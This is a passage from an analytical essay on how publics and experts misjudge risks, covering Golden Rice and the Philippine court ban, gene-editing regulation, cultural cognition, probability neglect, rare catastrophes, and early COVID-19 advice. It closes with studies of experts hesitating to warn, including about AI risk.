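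In 2012 researchers reported that a bowl of the rice gave Chinese schoolchildren about 60 percent of the vitamin A they needed in a day. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers couldn't show that they had obtained proper consent, and some parents didn't know the rice was genetically modified. This is a fair reason to distrust the people promoting the rice, though it doesn't make the rice less nutritious.

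### The Philippine ruling

The Philippines was the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. PhilRice, the state institute that helped develop it, received a permit for commercial growing in July 2021. In October 2022 six organisations, including Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG, and eight individuals went to court to stop the growing of both the rice and an eggplant with a gene that protects it from insects. On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) sided with them and revoked the permits.

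The court's reasons were partly about risk and partly about how officials had handled it. It said conflicting scientific views and uncertainty created potentially severe threats to people and the environment. It also found the government was not actively monitoring the crops, no rule required them to be labeled in the market, and the permits had no expiry date. An official confirmed that nobody was checking for health problems from Golden Rice, because its developers had already established that it was equivalent to ordinary rice. The complaint about labels was stronger for the eggplant than for Golden Rice, which a scientist told the court "announces itself" because it is yellow.

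The missing checks were a good reason to order better ones, but a much weaker reason to stop planting a crop that might prevent blindness. The Inquirer reports that the court later modified its ruling but kept the ban on growing both crops because of a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their impact. No crop, new or old, could meet that standard. It also leaves out the harm from waiting, which here falls on children with too little vitamin A.

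PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. The case was still under review in December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report cited by Manila Bulletin (2025), and no final ruling has been widely reported since. Meanwhile, officials approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

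MASIPAG opposes that rice too. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that the network fears harm to people's health and the environment, but also fears that corporations will own the seed and farmers will fall into debt. MASIPAG thinks governments should tackle malnutrition by reducing poverty. The argument about ownership is weaker for Golden Rice, because its developers agreed that small farmers in poor countries could save and replant the seed without paying a licence fee. The argument about poverty may be right, but wages won't rise soon enough to help a child who needs vitamin A this year.

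A court overruled the government's own experts at the request of campaigners, so this was not a case of a government giving in to public fear. A lawsuit by 14 petitioners also doesn't show what most Filipinos believe. Supporters of genetically modified crops campaign too. ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology, has held workshops for Philippine judges with Bayer's crop business and with CropLife, an industry association. Judges need to understand the science, but lessons from companies that sell seeds are likely to confirm MASIPAG's suspicions about who controls it.

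### Gene editing in Europe

European governments have argued about newer methods that the European Union calls new genomic techniques. These include gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. The EU has regulated gene-edited plants under its strict GM rules since a court decision in 2018. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal to relax this regulation.

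Under the deal, a plant with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most of the GM rules. Those rules would still apply to plants with more complicated changes or with tolerance to weedkiller. Sellers would have to label the seeds of the exempt plants but not the food made from them, and organic farmers could not use these plants. The new rules were not yet law in mid-2026, when The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* still described them as proposed.

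These rules make some allowance for people whose objection has nothing to do with safety. A farmer who rejects gene editing can check the seed label, but a shopper who rejects it would have to buy organic food, which costs more. As the National Academies recommended, a rule based only on risk would depend on what a plant can do, not on how a breeder made it.

England went further in relaxing its rules, and the High Court has found that the government acted unlawfully in doing so. Officials had wrongly advised the minister about his powers, and with correct advice he might have considered stronger measures on labelling. The Ecologist, whose former editor was the lead claimant, also reports that the court recognised organic farming as a distinct set of values. The court found fault with how the minister had made a decision that left people less able to avoid gene-edited food, but it did not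 find the food dangerous.

### Whether a mistaken fear can express a value

The most direct argument about such objections was between Sunstein and some of the researchers whose work he had used. Slovic believed that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect alongside that of experts. Sunstein replied in 2001 that the lay errors Slovic had documented undermined this claim. He developed his view in a 2005 book, *Laws of Fear: Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Slovic answered the book in a 2006 review, *Fear of Democracy*, written with the legal scholars Dan Kahan and Donald Braman and the communication scholar John Gastil.

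Kahan and his co-authors argued that people judge dangers in line with their idea of a good society, a habit they called *cultural cognition*. Someone who values free markets and self-reliance tends to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because the danger would justify regulating it. Someone who thinks commerce creates unfair inequality readily believes in the same danger. In a national survey they cited, these outlooks predicted people's fears better than income, education or political ideology.

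They concluded that Sunstein was treating values as errors. He wanted to give more power to expert agencies that weigh costs against benefits and are protected from public pressure. They argued that a dispute about nuclear power is partly about how people should live, so an agency that settles it by counting deaths has taken a side without admitting it. They wanted citizens to debate such policies, and governments to present them in ways that people with different outlooks could accept.

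Differences between groups were part of their evidence. In 1994 Flynn, Slovic and Mertz reported that white American men rated a range of hazards as less risky than white women or non-white people did. Most of the difference came from about 30 percent of the white men, who rated the risks very low. Kahan and his colleagues found the effect mainly among white men with hierarchical and individualistic outlooks, and suggested that these men were defending activities their status depended on. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* adds that scientists, most of whom are white men, also worry less about technology than the public does. Scientists' lower concern might therefore come from their position in society as well as their knowledge.

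GM food fits this pattern. HuffPost's *AAAS Scientists* reports that in Pew's survey 47 percent of men but only 28 percent of women thought GM food was safe to eat, as did 41 percent of white people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 24 percent of Black people. Scientific American points out that women and people of colour are more often the victims when technology goes wrong, and have had less say in decisions about it. That is a good explanation of greater worry about waste sites, which are more likely to be near poor neighbourhoods. It is less convincing for GM food, since men and women mostly eat the same food. Distrust after years of exclusion seems a better explanation, but distrust isn't evidence that the food is harmful. If unequal exposure matters, it also counts in favour of Golden Rice, because the children who lack vitamin A are poor and mostly not white.

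Sunstein's reply, *Misfearing* (2006), accepted that culture affects what people fear but denied that this made their beliefs any more reliable. People pick up beliefs about danger from those around them and let moral commitments influence their judgment of facts. He saw both as sources of error, alongside the availability heuristic. He argued that a democracy should respond to citizens' values but doesn't have to act on a false belief just because their values led them to it. By "misfearing" he meant both neglecting serious dangers and fearing small ones.

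Sunstein has the stronger argument about facts. If someone opposes Golden Rice because they think it is poisonous, the source of that belief, whether a newspaper or a distrust of capitalism, makes no difference to the children who would eat the rice. But Kahan and his co-authors are right that correcting the belief may not end the opposition. Scientific American gives the example of Pope Francis, who rejected genetic modification partly as an intrusion into God's domain. A feeding experiment could not answer that objection, and a toxicologist has no more authority on it than anyone else.

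One way to distinguish factual objections from objections about values is to ask whether people would still object if they accepted the experts' estimate of the risk. Overriding those who would change their minds requires only a good estimate and a reasonable balance of costs and benefits. Overriding those who would still object requires an argument about values. That argument is easier to make when objectors can avoid the product themselves and when a ban would hurt people who don't share their view. Labels therefore matter even for safe food, because they let objectors avoid it.

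Cultural cognition can also make people fear a risk too little. A man who values self-reliance may underestimate the danger of driving without a seat belt because he dislikes being told to wear one. If *Fear of Democracy* is right that experts shouldn't dismiss an egalitarian's fear of reactors as a mere error, they shouldn't dismiss this man's confidence that way either. By Sunstein's standard, his dislike of the rule deserves some weight, but his estimate of the risk does not.

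## Terrorism, climate change and catastrophes nobody has lived through

Sunstein thought that after 2001 Americans feared terrorism too much, by the standard of people who study risk, and climate change too little, by the standard of climate scientists. Well before the current argument about AI, then, experts were complaining that the public worried too little about a possible catastrophe. They often blamed the same habits of mind that others had blamed for the public's fear of nuclear reactors.

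### Terrorism and climate change

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, observed that the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism but done very little about climate change. The Iraq War alone had cost it more than the Kyoto Protocol was expected to cost. The United States never ratified that 1997 treaty, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

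This contrast doesn't prove that Americans feared the wrong thing. A country's spending on two risks doesn't show how large they are, and the war had motives besides fear of terrorism. Someone could also reject Kyoto as a poor bargain for the United States without underestimating climate change. In another article that year, Sunstein cited an estimate by the economists Nordhaus and Boyer that the treaty would cost the country $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits.

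Sunstein (2006), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, rejected the popular explanation that the United States failed to act on climate change because Americans wait for proof while Europeans take precautions. The United States was very cautious about abandoned waste sites and terrorism, and France and Germany wanted clearer proof of danger before the Iraq War. He argued that no country can be cautious about everything, because precautions create risks of their own.

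He accepted that Americans were comparing costs with benefits. They expected the fight against terrorism to make them safer soon at an acceptable cost, and cuts in emissions to do little for them in the near future. But he argued that several habits distorted the comparison. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave everyone a vivid example of terrorism, while few people could picture a victim of climate change. Probability neglect led people to ignore how unlikely another attack was. Terrorists also provoke outrage, and people short-sightedly discount harm that is decades away.

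Sunstein added in a later newspaper column, *Why the apathy on climate change?* (2013), that warming is gradual and doesn't disgust anyone. The thinning of the ozone layer got people's attention more easily, he wrote, because they feared skin cancer.

Fear of terrorism did harm too. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites a study that found fear reduced demand for air travel by as much as 30 percent. Some of those passengers drove instead, which is more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch caused about 1,600 additional American road deaths in the year after the September 11 attacks. Like the deaths of Japanese people who heated their homes less after Fukushima, these resulted from a response to the danger.

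### What people would pay to remove arsenic

Sunstein and Zeckhauser tested probability neglect by asking Harvard law students the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. Within each group, some read only that the disease was cancer, while others also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". The table gives the average answers.

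| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $59 (19 students) | $241 (20 students) |
| Vivid | $212 (15 students) | $250 (13 students) |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment about fourfold when the description was plain. When it was vivid, the increase in the average was small enough to be chance, and the median payment fell from $200 to $100. So the students were insensitive to probability only when the description was frightening.

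The groups were tiny and nobody had to pay, though an earlier version at the University of Chicago produced a similar pattern. The list of amounts may also have inflated the answers. The smallest amount above zero was $25, but if avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $5 million, as in Happyville, removing a 1 in 1,000,000 risk is worth only $5. The list can't explain why the vivid description more than tripled what students would pay to remove the smaller risk.

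Other experiments found the same thing. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1 percent risk and $18 for a 99 percent risk. For a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Anger seems to have a similar effect. Sandman and colleagues found that people reacted to a tenfold difference in risk from radon but not to the same difference in risk from nuclear waste. Changing the source from radon to nuclear waste affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

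These results are good evidence that people overreact to small risks that frighten or anger them, but much weaker evidence about the risks they neglect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that someone who ignores probability will also respond too little to a harm that is very likely. But that person still has to be thinking about the harm, so probability neglect can't explain why people are calm about a danger they rarely think about.

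### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) described how societies misjudge and mismanage disasters that are global and extremely rare. He wrote that the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar and vivid hazards, but argued that experts worry more about these rare catastrophes.

One reason he gave is the *unavailability heuristic*. People can't recall an example of something that has never happened, so they treat it as unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, had made a similar argument in 2008 in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, using research on floods. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when heavily subsidised, and they prepare for floods no larger than the ones they remember. Dams and levees stop the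 small floods, which makes people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly losses go up.

*Existential risks* threaten human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate them because nobody has experienced an extinction. The closest event may be the eruption of the Toba volcano roughly 75,000 years ago, which some researchers think killed most people alive at the time, but nobody left a record of it.

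Wiener's second reason is *mass numbing*: people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Yudkowsky describes a survey that asked people what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from chlorinated drinking water raised the average offer only from $3.78 to $15.23. In the break-even formula, mass numbing is a mistake about the size of the harm, *H*, and not its probability, so a person could judge the chance of a catastrophe accurately and still worry far too little about it.

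Wiener also blames *underdeterrence*, where the threat of punishment is too weak to make people careful. Suppose a laboratory with $1 billion in assets does work that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the laboratory can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend $10 million a year to eliminate the danger. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no court to make it pay anything. Unbiased, well-informed managers could make the same choice, so teaching them about risk wouldn't help.

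### Precaution when nobody can learn from the first disaster

Wiener argues that the best reason to act in advance is that people will be unable to learn from experience. This is a better reason than uncertainty, which critics of the precautionary principle say can't justify restricting something because almost everything is uncertain.

People can learn from most hazards after something goes wrong. Investigators study each plane crash, and manufacturers change their designs. If a new type of factory might explode but making every factory safe would be very expensive, it can be sensible to wait and see whether one does. Officials could have taken the same approach to Golden Rice by letting farmers grow it, looking for health problems and withdrawing it if they found any. Nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that ends civilisation, so the same degree of uncertainty can justify waiting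 in the case of the factory and acting in the case of the catastrophe.

Wiener's argument depends only on whether people can recover and learn, so it doesn't favour whichever side is more frightened. However, experts can't learn from catastrophes that haven't happened either. Engineers know the Reactor Safety Study was too optimistic about core melts because reactors melted down. There is no such record to check a forecast of human extinction against. The case for precaution is therefore strongest where the experts' numbers are least reliable. This supports precautions that would be worth their cost over a wide range of estimates more than expensive ones that are worthwhile only if a particular estimate is right.

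Wiener himself warned that precautions against rare catastrophes could be misdirected, and that some might cause a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution has a probability *q* of causing a harm as large as the one it is meant to prevent. It is then worth having only when

*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H* + *qH* < *pH*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*rH*) + *q*/*r*

As *H* grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, but the second doesn't change. So when the harm is as large as extinction, the cost of a precaution may hardly matter, but the risk the precaution creates matters just as much.

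In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that technology for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Suppose an asteroid big enough to destroy civilisation arrives once in a million years, and a defence system would stop nine out of ten. The system makes people safer only if the yearly chance that someone uses it to cause such an impact is below 0.9 in a million, and that chance might well be higher.

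The formula also shows how governments can set the wrong priorities. If *H* is large enough, a precaution against almost any imaginable catastrophe passes the test, however small *p* is. No government can pay for all of these precautions, so it has to compare them, and without experience of the catastrophes, it may choose the precaution backed by the most compelling story.

### Why people may ignore an honest warning

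The economist Colo (2022) showed in *Cassandra's Curse* that even an unbiased public might ignore expert forecasts of rare harms. Colo and Pommey (2026) extended this idea in *Communication Failure*. In their model, an expert knows how much damage a shared problem such as climate change will do and wants the best total outcome for everyone, but nobody else can verify what the expert says.

A simple version has *n* identical countries. A country that emits *e* gains *e* − *e*²/2 from doing so, and suffers damage of *θ*/2 times the square of the world's total emissions, where *θ* is the severity of climate change. If every country emits the same amount, the total is *ne*. A country that emits slightly more gains 1 − *e* per unit and adds *θne* to its own damage, so it stops where these are equal:

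*e* = 1/(1 + *nθ*)

The expert also counts the damage to the other countries. This makes the cost of each extra unit *n* times as large, so the expert would like each country to emit only

*e* = 1/(1 + *n*²*θ*)

The countries would choose this amount by themselves only if they thought the severity was *nθ*, or *n* times its true value.

Suppose there are ten countries and *θ* is 0.01. Each country emits 0.91, but the expert wants each to emit 0.5 and could achieve this by convincing them that *θ* is 0.1. The countries can work this out, so they expect the expert to exaggerate. If everybody knows that *θ* is between 0.01 and 0.05, the expert would prefer them to believe it is 0.05 whatever its true value. They therefore learn nothing from a warning that it is 0.05, and go on acting on what they believed before. Hanson's safety regulator has the same difficulty getting people to take a warning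 seriously.

Colo and Pommey find that communication tends to fail when there are many contributors, the damage to each is small, and the range of possible damage is narrow. They think real climate scientists tell the truth, but their audience has a reason to discount what they say. They also cite experiments by Arthur Lupia in which people's trust in a speaker depended on whether they thought the speaker was knowledgeable and shared their interests. Political affiliation made no further difference.

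In the model, inaction doesn't prove that people fear a risk too little. A country that knows exactly how severe climate change will be still emits 0.91, because other countries suffer nine-tenths of the damage it does. This calls for a different remedy, a shared limit. If the ten countries vote on one, each wants the same limit as the expert, who no longer has a reason to exaggerate. By this reasoning, people should trust experts who advise them on a law more than experts who ask them to make a voluntary sacrifice. This matters for overrides because they are usually laws. However, the interests of real voters differ much more than those of ten identical countries.

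This explanation fits poorly with how Americans responded to the damage to the ozone layer. Many stopped buying aerosol sprays in the 1970s, before the government banned the harmful propellants. The model implies that they should have ignored the scientists, because one person's spray cans had practically no effect on that person's own risk of skin cancer. Sunstein's explanation, that skin cancer frightened people, fits better.

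### Whether the same biases can explain both errors

Availability can supposedly make people fear a risk too much or too little, so it might explain any result. In his chapter, Yudkowsky suggested that people might underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened, but he also complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. One could then attribute public calm about AI to the lack of a past AI catastrophe, or public fear to the films. Both explanations could be partly true, but availability doesn't predict either reaction unless someone decides beforehand whether films count as examples.

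It does make some predictions that could fail, and the record so far is mixed.

| What availability predicts | What happened |
|---|---|
| People insure against a disaster after it happens and stop as they forget it | Earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then steadily declines |
| Fear of terrorism fades as the 2001 attacks recede | Strong support for stopping terrorism at the expense of rights fell from almost 50 percent in 2001 to 30 percent in 2003, but fear of terrorism showed no notable change over about 15 years |
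| People everywhere neglect a gradual harm with no vivid victims | Americans showed little concern about climate change, but Europeans wanted action |
| New technologies cause little fear until something goes wrong | Many people feared GM food, and feared nuclear power before Three Mile Island |

The insurance figures are the best evidence for availability, because the risk of an earthquake doesn't rise and fall with people's memories. Experiments also show that the mechanism is real. In one, students who read about an invented illness with easily imagined symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students whose version had symptoms that were harder to imagine, such as an inflamed liver.

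The other rows are harder to explain. News coverage may have kept terrorism vivid, but we would need to measure the coverage rather than infer this from people's continued fear. Sunstein called Europe's willingness to act on climate change "a real puzzle", and described his whole account of national differences as a hypothesis he couldn't prove. He answered that availability is only one influence on how people weigh costs and benefits, and that cutting emissions would have been unusually expensive for the United States. This is plausible, but it means availability alone did not explain the difference.

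He also cited a study by David Vogel that linked Europe's hostility to GM food to mad cow disease, which had damaged trust in food regulators. That explanation may be right too, but it was fitted afterwards, because few people would have predicted that a cattle disease would turn shoppers against modified maize. And many Americans oppose GM food without having been through a similar crisis.

Sunstein did make one forecast. He wrote in 2007 that Americans would support significant action on climate change only if they thought the cost was acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, showed that they would benefit fairly soon. In 2022 Congress passed a large climate law based mainly on subsidies, which hide the cost from consumers better than a fuel tax does, and in 2025 it cut back many of those subsidies. The 2022 law fits the forecast, but it would be a stronger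 test if someone had separately measured how costly voters thought the law was. Otherwise one could take any support for a climate policy as proof that people thought it was cheap.

Wiener's claim is easier to test because it implies that experts should think unprecedented catastrophes more likely than the public does. If both groups answered the same question and the public gave the higher estimate, that would cast doubt on the claim. A higher estimate from experts would support it only weakly. People who are already worried about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it, so specialists might be more worried than the public even if the public's estimate were accurate.

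Specialists can also have the same biases as everyone else. Someone who thinks about the end of the world every day can easily think of examples, even if they are all imaginary. Detailed scenarios are also misleadingly persuasive. Yudkowsky describes a study from the early 1980s in which one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A specialist with a detailed story about how a catastrophe would unfold could make the same mistake.

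Yudkowsky warned that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning if they look for biases only in those who disagree with them. Showing that the public is prone to a bias doesn't show that its estimate is wrong, let alone that the experts' is right. Researchers could compare people's attitudes to radon with studies of lung cancer patients' homes, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, they can compare attitudes only with the experts' arguments.

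## Early COVID-19, when expert advice changed direction within weeks

In the first two months of 2020, many commentators and officials told Americans not to be so frightened of a new coronavirus. By the end of March, some of the same people were calling for much more caution. It took only weeks to find out whether the public had been overreacting, whereas arguments about radon and reactors have gone on for decades.

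### From reassurance to alarm

The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January. Three days later, KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* reported that influenza had already killed 6,600 Americans that winter, while the new virus had killed 26 people in all. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine, called the risk from the coronavirus "trivial" and said the virus made people anxious because it was new, mysterious and foreign. On 1 February an opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) attributed the fear to the availability heuristic, because earlier scares such as Ebola and Zika came easily to mind.

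Sunstein gave a similar diagnosis in a Bloomberg Opinion column in late February. He wrote that nobody could yet say how large the threat was, but that "a lot of people are more scared than they have any reason to be", which he attributed to probability neglect. He said that most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching the virus, even if they travelled to Italy. Unless the outbreak was soon contained, he expected fear to do more economic damage than the risk warranted. He advised officials to tell people how low their chance of infection was.

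On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!", saying that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. The same day Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, said on television that there was "no need to change anything" in daily life.

Sunstein reached a very different verdict in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, published on 26 March, in which he argued that the country should continue with expensive precautions. Greenstone and Nigam, at the University of Chicago, had estimated that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million deaths over seven months. American regulators value avoiding a death at about $10 million, which makes the benefit $17 trillion. The researchers reduced this to just over $8 trillion because many of the people saved would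 be old. A team at the University of Wyoming studied stricter distancing, including school closures, and estimated a net benefit of about $5 trillion, though a very slow economic recovery could eliminate it.

Michigan Public's *Why There Are So Many Different Guidelines For Face Masks* (2020) reports that the official advice on masks changed on 3 April, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings in public. Two days later, Adams was promoting masks and warning that the next week would be "our Pearl Harbor moment", according to The Washington Times (2020).

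Some experts had been more careful from the start. On 23 January, Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) warned that what scientists didn't know about a new infection mattered as well as what they knew. Greenberg (2020), in *As Trump criticizes, a look back at Fauci's early coronavirus statements*, shows that Fauci regularly added a warning to his reassurances. On 22 February he said the risk was very low but could change rapidly, and on 29 February he repeated that things could change.

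The advice on masks also mixed a claim about whether they worked with a plea to save them for hospitals. On 27 March Fauci explained that telling people they didn't need a mask had meant that those who needed one most should get priority. He said that if masks were unlimited, the public could get some protection from wearing them. So people who took the earlier advice as an estimate of how well masks work were misled.

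Officials also had a scientific reason to change their minds. Masks are more useful if people without symptoms spread the virus, and in January Fauci had said that such people had never driven an outbreak of a respiratory virus. By June he was saying that they could infect others. Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (2020) quotes Adams's defence, "When we learn better, we do better." This is a good reason to change advice when the science changes, but it doesn't excuse presenting advice about supply as advice about effectiveness. The new advice may also have been too confident. A large trial in Bangladesh later found that surgical masks modestly reduced infections with symptoms, with no clear effect for cloth masks.

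### How worried people were

Polls from February show little sign of panic. Marist Poll's *Concerns About Coronavirus, But Not Close to Home* (2020) found that 66 percent of Americans thought the virus was a real threat, but only 1 percent had changed their travel plans because of it. AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020) reports that people polled from 13 to 16 February were more concerned about flu. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu scarier than coronavirus for Americans, February poll finds*, 22 percent were extremely or very worried that they or a relative would catch the coronavirus, and 55 percent were not too worried or not worried at all.

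Worry then rose quickly. The figures below come from Gallup (2020) and from Gallup's *10 Key Findings*, which also reports Marist's March results.

| Share of American adults | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that they or their family would be exposed (Gallup) | 36% | 60% |
| Concerned about the virus spreading to their community (Marist) | 44% | 70% |
| Confident that the government could handle an outbreak (Gallup) | 77% | 61% |

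These polls measured worry and confidence, not how likely people thought they were to catch the virus, so they couldn't show whether people overestimated their own risk, as Sunstein claimed.

Worry also matched the danger better in some groups than in others. In Gallup's February poll, 49 percent of non-white Americans were worried, compared with 29 percent of white Americans, and non-white groups later had some of the highest death rates. But only 30 percent of people over 65 were worried, compared with 40 percent of those under 30, although the disease was far more dangerous to older people. By mid-March, when the models Sunstein would soon cite implied that more than a million lives were at stake, over six in ten Americans still thought the news media had exaggerated the risks at least slightly.

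The worried minority feared the virus too much by the standard of doctors like Schaffner in January, while many of the others feared it too little by the standard of the economists Sunstein relied on in March.

### Mistaking a low case count for a low risk

Much of the early reassurance rested on the small number of confirmed cases. In *Risk of coronavirus is 'extremely low' in U.S*, the television station KARE 11 reported only six confirmed cases in a country of more than 300 million people and quoted a specialist who called the risk extremely low. An opinion piece in The New York Times mentioned that only 12 Americans had the virus while arguing that fear distorts people's judgment of danger.

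Dividing six by 300 million gives the share of Americans already known to be infected, but the chance that an American will become infected later depends mostly on how fast the virus spreads. If an outbreak starts with 15 cases and doubles every three days, it reaches about 15,000 cases after 30 days and 16 million after 60. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or more careful, but people will be careful too late if they wait until the case count looks frightening.

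The count was also unreliable. In late February the epidemiologist Michael Mina warned that without testing "we just don't know what's circulating", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus news* (2020). The United States had 24 confirmed cases on 29 February and more than 80,000 on 26 March. Some of that increase came from wider testing, so the February figure was too low.

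Comparing deaths from the virus with deaths from flu repeated the mistake, because flu was an established disease and the virus had barely begun to spread. Flu kills up to 61,000 Americans in a bad year. COVID-19 killed roughly 350,000 in 2020, despite the precautions people took. At a White House briefing on 31 January, Fauci had said that doctors could be fairly certain how a flu season would go but knew much less about the new virus.

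The comparison returned in April, after the restrictions had begun to work. MarketWatch's *Are We Overreacting to the Coronavirus?* (2020) reports that some economists and business leaders thought the restrictions had cost too much for a disease that might kill only about 55,000 Americans. But the death toll under the restrictions doesn't measure how many people would have died without them, and it passed 55,000 before the end of the month.

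### The case for acting early

A few people argued for strong precautions in January. *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020), a short note dated 26 January, called for limits on travel early in an outbreak, when nobody knows much about the virus.

They argued that data from past epidemics would underestimate how fast a virus could spread, because people now travel more. They also expected early estimates of contagiousness to be too low, since a few *superspreaders* cause many of the infections. Suppose that 99 patients in every 100 infect one other person each and the hundredth infects 101. The average is two, so the epidemic doubles with each round of infection. But researchers who study only ten patients will miss the superspreader about nine times out of ten and conclude that the epidemic isn't growing.

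Much of the note holds up well. It warned that people without symptoms might pass airport temperature checks and spread the virus, and that mass infection would overwhelm contact tracing. Its best argument is that reducing contact between people works even if scientists have misjudged the virus. If cases double every three days, starting a measure 15 days sooner means starting with one thirty-second as many infections. Governments can also lift a travel limit that turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't impose one retroactively.

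The note was wrong, however, to say that practically all the uncertainty made the problem worse. It said early estimates of the death rate would be too low because deaths come weeks after infections. But the official count also missed many mild cases, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. Fauci made this point at a Council on Foreign Relations event. He said the true rate was probably lower than the 2 percent estimated at the time, and later studies mostly supported him.

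Norman and his co-authors also claimed that governments must not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis when a risk could bring ruin. If each pandemic has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and it falls towards zero as the number of pandemics grows. The arithmetic is right if the chance stays the same, but the note contained no evidence that this virus had any particular chance of causing extinction, and no explanation of how strict the limits should be or when they should end. The same argument would have supported drastic limits for SARS in 2003, which killed 774 people before health workers stopped it.

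The three authors had applied the same principle to genetically modified crops in 2014. Their success with the coronavirus is more plausibly due to what they said about contagion, which doesn't apply to crops, than to the principle. If that success vindicated the principle, it would also be a reason to ban crops that people have eaten for decades without detectable harm.

### Why experts may hesitate to warn

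An expert who warns of an unlikely disaster will usually seem to have been wrong. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reported ten studies with 5,342 participants in which people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they feared blame if nothing happened.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their willingness to warn at 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they couldn't. Yet the vaccine would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.1 percent, since a virus that killed 2 million people would do $10 trillion of harm at $5 million a death. An expert who recommends it will still look alarmist 19 times out of 20, because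 the virus won't appear.

Another study described a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing 1 million, which gives nearly the same expected number of deaths. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely. Caviola and colleagues also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers considered two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but milder. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely risk (an average rating of 3.56, compared with 2.96 for the likely one).

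Participants described what they would do or feel, so the studies can't show how often real experts keep quiet. Even those who would have to give their names leaned slightly towards warning. But if experts do hold back, their public statements will make unlikely disasters seem less likely than the experts privately believe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises this concern about AI researchers and cites an argument that climate scientists understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) mentions two other motives for silence, fear of losing research funding and fear of attracting regulation.

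A scientist who predicts a catastrophe may also get interviews and book contracts, and an organisation that campaigns against one needs donors to stay worried. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial that compared warnings about AI to "a magician's sleight of hand" that distracts people from real problems. Someone who warns of a 5 percent chance is also hard to prove wrong. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet suggests keeping long records of such predictions and scoring them. If someone made 100 independent warnings at 5 percent and the estimates were right, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that none came true, so a record with no disasters would be strong evidence that the estimates were too high. This can't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

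Which incentive is stronger probably depends on the expert's job. A health official may lose the public's trust by causing needless panic, while a campaigner may lose support by admitting a danger is small. Adjusting every expert estimate in the same direction would therefore be a mistake. Caviola and colleagues recommend letting experts warn anonymously, which removes the fear of blame. An anonymous survey would also remove the reward of publicity, but it would still over-represent worried experts if they were more likely to answer.

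### What a bias can't show about a risk

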